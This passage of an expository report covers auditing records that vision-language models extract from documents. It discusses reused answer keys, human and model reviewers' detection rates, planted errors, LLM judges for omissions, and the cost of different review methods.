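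According to the PCAOB, carrying over an old test works especially well with purchased software that the customer can't modify. It suits a VLM on a provider's servers much less, since the provider can change the model and the customer may be unable to verify that it hasn't changed. The PCAOB also notes that an unchanged program can depend on other data, as when a program that calculates interest needs a correct table of rates. A VLM's output likewise depends on the instructions, the schema, the image resolution and the reasoning setting.

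A user should therefore store the model's exact version and all these settings with every entry. If the version changes halfway through an archive, the auditor needs to estimate a separate error rate for each half, and can then combine the two rates with weights, as for any other groups.

If the source archive stays the same, an auditor can reuse a random sample of items from its pages when a new model reads them. The auditor looks up those items in the new record and estimates its omission rate without going back to the pages. A sample of entries from the old record can't be reused to estimate the new record's fabrication rate, because the new model may have invented entries that the old record didn't contain. Full lists of the items on randomly chosen pages are more useful in the long run, because the auditor can check each new record against them for both omissions and fabrications.

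Using the same key for both models also makes the comparison more precise. With separate samples, each model would need to be tested on about 2,300 independent fields to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate. With a shared key, the comparison depends only on the fields that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a key has 3,000 fields, of which the old model got 30 wrong and the new one 25. If the new model corrected 20 old errors and made 15 new ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 15 new errors are still worth checking because they could be more serious than the 20 that were corrected, for example if the new model invented a medicine where the old one only misspelt one.

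The auditor still needs fresh pages after someone uses the key to improve the instructions, or when the documents change. A key made from last year's typed delivery notes can't show how the new model handles this year's handwritten ones.

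## Trials of people and models as reviewers

An audit works only if the checker notices when an entry differs from its source. If the checker overlooks a quarter of the errors, a record with 2% of its fields wrong will seem to have 1.5% wrong. The same risk arises when a person resolves differences between the entries of two typists or two models.

### How much inspectors miss

In their review of clinical data, Garza and colleagues put the error rate of human inspection in other fields at 16.4% to 30.0%, and doubt that checking by eye works as well as automatic checks during data entry. They cite five works published between 1966 and 1994, on subjects including complex equipment and shadows on chest X-rays. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a 2017 panel paper by See, Drury and colleagues, gives a similar range of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks. The two ranges aren't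 independent, because the second comes from a 1975 book by Drury and Fox that is also one of Garza's five sources.

See and colleagues put the lowest error rate for very simple accept-or-reject tasks at about one in a thousand. The error rate for comparing a typed 75 with a printed 75 is probably closer to that than the rate for finding an unrecorded box in a photograph of a full shelf.

Inspection consists mainly of searching for possible faults and deciding whether each is real. People do worse at the searching, and they miss real faults much more often than they report false ones. Inspectors miss more faults when they have too little time and raise more false alarms when they have too much. According to See and colleagues, inspectors should work for at most two hours without a break.

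Inspectors also differ a lot. In studies of more than 1,000 airport security officers, differences between officers often affected results far more than the conditions the researchers varied. But no test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so an office can't rely on an aptitude test to pick good reviewers and has to measure how well they do the actual work.

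### When errors are rare

In the same panel paper, Drury writes that human detection "becomes ineffective" in factories where about one item in a million is defective. Manufacturers there instead watch for changes in the process, such as a shift in the average size of a part. An office could track the number of entries per page, since a sudden fall may mean the model has started dropping rows. VLM records have far more errors than one in a million, and Drury's remark doesn't show at what rate reviewers begin to do worse.

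A calculation shows one reason why rare errors make reviewing difficult. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 fields, catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the right ones.

| Fields wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

In the last row, the reviewer is wrong in about 25 of every 26 objections. Someone who is wrong that often may well start accepting doubtful entries, and the detection rate will then fall below 80%.

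### Planting errors to test a reviewer

A supervisor can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in a copy of the record. The supervisor changes some fields, keeps a list of the changes, and gives the copy to the reviewer without revealing which fields changed. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. The supervisor reverses the changes before anyone uses the record.

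The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. If the reviewer found 24 real errors, the record probably had about 24/0.8 = 30, so about six are left. At the ends of the interval, the estimated total would be 27 or 36.

Planting errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of fabrications but only 20% of omissions. If the supervisor plants 40 fabrications and 10 omissions, the reviewer will catch 38 + 2 = 40 of the 50, or 80%. But if the model's own errors are 10 fabrications and 40 omissions, the same reviewer will catch only about 35% of them. The supervisor should therefore calculate a separate rate for each type of error and weight the rates by the mix of types found in an audit of the model's output.

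Realistic omissions are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from doctors' notes to test AI reviewers. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In a stock record, deleting a row can leave a gap in the line numbers that a model's own omission would not leave.

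Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep the reviewer more alert than usual. For example, adding 50 errors to a record that has 10 makes them six times as frequent. Planting a few errors in each of many batches gives a fairer test.

### People checking AI drafts

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a planted-error study that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some physicians edited a draft but left the error in. Of the physicians, 75% considered the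 drafts safe.

More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity doesn't explain this result. One possible cause is *anchoring*, in which a suggested answer pulls a person's judgment towards it. The study can't isolate that effect because every message came with a draft. A similar problem may have affected the nurses whose second checks were guided by the first nurse.

In other studies, people check data that a model extracted from research papers. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a 2025 study, extraction by a customised GPT took less than 14 minutes per paper including human review, 22 minutes less than extraction by a person. The model took 27 seconds, so human review accounted for nearly all of the time. The model's answers agreed with human extraction 91% of the time in one set of papers and 89% in the other, so the reviewer still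 had many possible errors to check.

A randomized trial from 2026, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller time saving. People took an average of 27.5 minutes with a model's help and 34.5 minutes without it. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, and the paper concludes that using the model maintains data quality. But accuracy with the model was measured on only nine items, so even with all nine correct, the true error rate could be as high as 28%.

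Even well-designed comparisons have trouble measuring working time. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had people verify data extracted by Claude models from 2023 and 2024, while a parallel group worked without AI. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which group had produced them. Classifying the errors still required subjective judgment, and the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

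### Why a reviewer overlooks a missing entry

Suppose a reviewer's screen shows the record of the delivery note, and clicking a value highlights its source in the note. The record lists gloves (40) and syringes (75) but omits masks. The reviewer clicks both values, correctly confirms that they match the note, and approves the record. Because the record has no entry for masks, the reviewer has nothing to click that would highlight the line for masks in the note.

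*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafts written by AI. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. Omissions from records are easier to find, because a page or shelf holds a fixed set of items and an auditor can sample regions of it. The paper similarly says that researchers can measure recall for searches of a fixed set of documents, but not for a single piece of generated writing.

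Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the Biro study caught omissions about as often as other errors. That may be because a physician who reads a patient's message already has some idea of what the reply should include. A stockroom manager would likewise notice gloves missing from a record if the room always has them. Such expectations don't help a reviewer notice the omission of an item that arrived yesterday, or of one name among thousands in a register.

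Clinicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite found only 50.4% of the omissions, even with the source document beside the text.

### Models as judges

Fox and colleagues tested whether a second model, acting as a judge, can find omissions in finished notes of medical consultations. The judges read transcripts and notes as text, so the results apply only by analogy to records made from images. The test set had 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with a fact added or altered, and 112 clean notes.

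Given a flawed note and its clean twin, eight versions of a GPT-based judge rated the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when it had added or altered content. When it had an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. (Ties counted as half.)

In real use there is no clean twin to compare with. The table shows how often several judges flagged single notes.

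| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-based, asked about unsupported content | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-based, also asked about missing content | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-based, both questions, average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, both questions, one score | 19.9% | 2.1% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
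| Lists and checks the facts in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the GPT-based judge about missing content made it flag far more notes, but many of the extra ones were clean. Gemini did better but still found only a fifth of the omissions, compared with 91% of the additions and alterations. Its advantage may come partly from reasoning, since Gemini used a little and the GPT-based judges in the table used none.

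In the last two rows, the model first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note. This source-to-record check works better because each listed fact gives the model something definite to look for. The figures may slightly overstate performance, because Fox and colleagues settled the flagging rules for these two methods after seeing results. On notes set aside for a separate test, the method with separate steps found 20.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.1% of the clean notes.

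If 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the single-call method would find 37 of them and raise 56 false alarms. The method with separate steps would find 25 and raise 24 false alarms. It also names the missing fact, so a person can check the flag quickly, but it costs about ten times as much when each consultation has only one note.

Listing facts from the source is a poor way to find invented facts. With Gemini as the checker, two versions of the list-based method correctly ranked notes with added or altered content 58% and 70% of the time, while an ordinary Gemini judge correctly ranked all 20 such pairs. A model reviewer, like a clerk, therefore has to check the record against the source as well as the source against the record.

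None of the methods worked when a note was missing its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. Thresholds from the test set also did not work on notes from commercial products, so users would have to adjust them on their own documents. Records with one row per item may be easier to check, because an item either has a row or doesn't. But for an image, the list of facts has to come from another reading, which may skip the same line as the first. Still, in the Consensus Entropy experiment, comparing a second transcription with the first identified bad pages better than asking a judge did.

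### Filtering out invented values

A judge can also filter out doubtful values. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, studied what VLMs write when part of a document is damaged or missing. They made 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images for three tasks. Every model tested sometimes presented information that was not visible in the image as if it were, and did so more often for numbers than for text.

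That difference matters for records because a reader can sometimes guess a damaged word from its context, but not a damaged quantity. To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces parts of a model's internal activity and measures how the output changes. The results strongly linked the inventions to errors in the vision encoder, which the text-writing part of the model could then amplify.

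A language model that filtered the finished answers reduced users' exposure to the fabrications by 36% on average, and by up to 88%. As with deleting unconfirmed entries from a list of objects, whether a filter helps depends on how many of the values it removes are genuine. A filter that only deletes values also cannot restore a row the model left out.

### Training a model to mark what it can't read

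Another approach is to train the model to leave a visible gap where it cannot read a character. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), by He, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to copy clear characters, copy partly hidden but recognisable ones with a warning tag, and replace unreadable ones with a marker. In one example, a digit in the carbohydrate content on a nutrition label was hidden. An ordinary Qwen model wrote 54.1g, while the trained model wrote the 5, a marker for the hidden digit, and then .1g.

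The model learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. The reward combined separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text. Each score was 1 minus a character error rate, calculated by dividing the number of character errors by the length of the longer text.

On 400 test items from cards, receipts and other documents, the trained model averaged 58.1%, compared with 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Learning from examples accounted for most of the gain, since the model already scored 52.2% before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only clear characters lowered its score on unclear ones from 61.3% to 44.2%. Its results on ordinary reading tests barely changed.

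The comparison with other models probably exaggerates the benefit. GPT-4o did well on the ordinary reading tests but scored only 22.8% on the clear characters, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of its low score. The results table also gives identical figures for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL in all 16 columns, which looks like a copying mistake. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores measure similarity to the correct text, so they don't show how often the model marked a readable character as hidden.

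Because a number field can't hold such a marker, the schema needs a text field or a separate field for legibility.

### Confidence scores and source locations

A *confidence score* estimates how likely a value is to be right. It can come from the model's token probabilities, from prompting the model to rate its confidence, or from a separate program. The office sends values that score below a threshold to a person and accepts the rest.

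Token probabilities can mislead because a common word can be very probable even when the page has a different one. Combining several kinds of evidence can work better, as it did in the test at the bank OCBC. A null can also be given a score, which may reveal a field that is filled in on the page but that the model left blank, but a row missing from the record can't be scored.

A *source location* is the box on the page or the line of text that the model gives as the source of a value. It removes most of the searching, which is the part of inspection that people do worst, and leaves the reviewer to decide whether the value is correct. If the box is empty or contains a different number, the reviewer has found an error. But a location can also make a misfiled value more convincing. If the record lists 12 for gloves and the highlighted box contains a 12, the reviewer has to read the rest of the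 line to see that the 12 refers to masks. The students who extracted data in pairs overlooked this kind of error, and highlighting only the number would make it easier to miss.

Locations on a page can help reviewers find omissions, as positions drawn on a photograph can. A program shades every part of the page that an entry refers to, and the reviewer reads only the rest. On the delivery note, the line for masks would be left unshaded. This works less well on photographs, where an unshaded area may contain nothing, and it fails if one entry's box also covers the omitted line.

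| Signal | Fabrication | Omission | Substitution | Misfiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Some | Blank fields only, not missing rows | Some | Rarely from reading confidence alone |
| Marker for unreadable text | Guesses at damaged text | Shows a gap where the model noticed unreadable text | Guesses at damaged text | No |
| Source location | Yes, if the reviewer looks | Only through unshaded parts of the page | Yes, if the reviewer looks | Only if the reviewer reads the headings too |
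| Filter that deletes doubtful values | Some | No | Can delete the wrong value but not supply the right one | Only if it checks the value's row and column |

### Reviewing everything, reviewing flags or starting again

None of these trials compares full review, review of flagged entries and blind re-entry on the same VLM record. A worked example with mostly invented numbers can show how their benefits and drawbacks differ. Suppose a record has 10,000 fields. Of these, 160 have wrong values, and another 40 values from the source are missing.

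A reviewer who compares an entry with the source catches 75% of the wrong values, in line with the inspection studies. A program flags 1,000 fields, which include 120 of the 160 wrong values. Blind re-entry, the second step of double keying, catches 90% of both kinds of error. Re-entering a field takes about 2.6 times as much work as checking it, based on the ratio of 36 minutes to 14 in the study of the customised GPT.

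| Method | Units of work | Wrong values found | Omissions found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review flagged entries | 1,000 | 90 | 0 | 110 |
| Review every entry | 10,000 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Blind re-entry | 26,000 | 144 | 36 | 20 |

Reviewing only the flagged entries is by far the cheapest way to find errors, at about 11 units each, but it leaves more than half of them in the record. Reviewing the unflagged entries too costs 300 units for each additional error found. Moving from full review to blind re-entry costs about 267 units per additional error, so an office that can afford a full review may do better to re-enter part of the record instead, especially where omissions matter. A better flagging program or a more careful reviewer would change this comparison. The detection rates used here are invented, but an office can measure its own by planting errors.

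A model can also do the blind re-entry. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested two AI tools as replacements for one of the two people who extract data from research papers. Compared with data that two people had extracted from 30 articles, Elicit had 92% precision and 92% recall, and ChatGPT had 91% precision and 89% recall. A tool with those scores would cost little and expose many of a person's mistakes, but someone would still have to resolve the differences, including those caused by the tool's errors.
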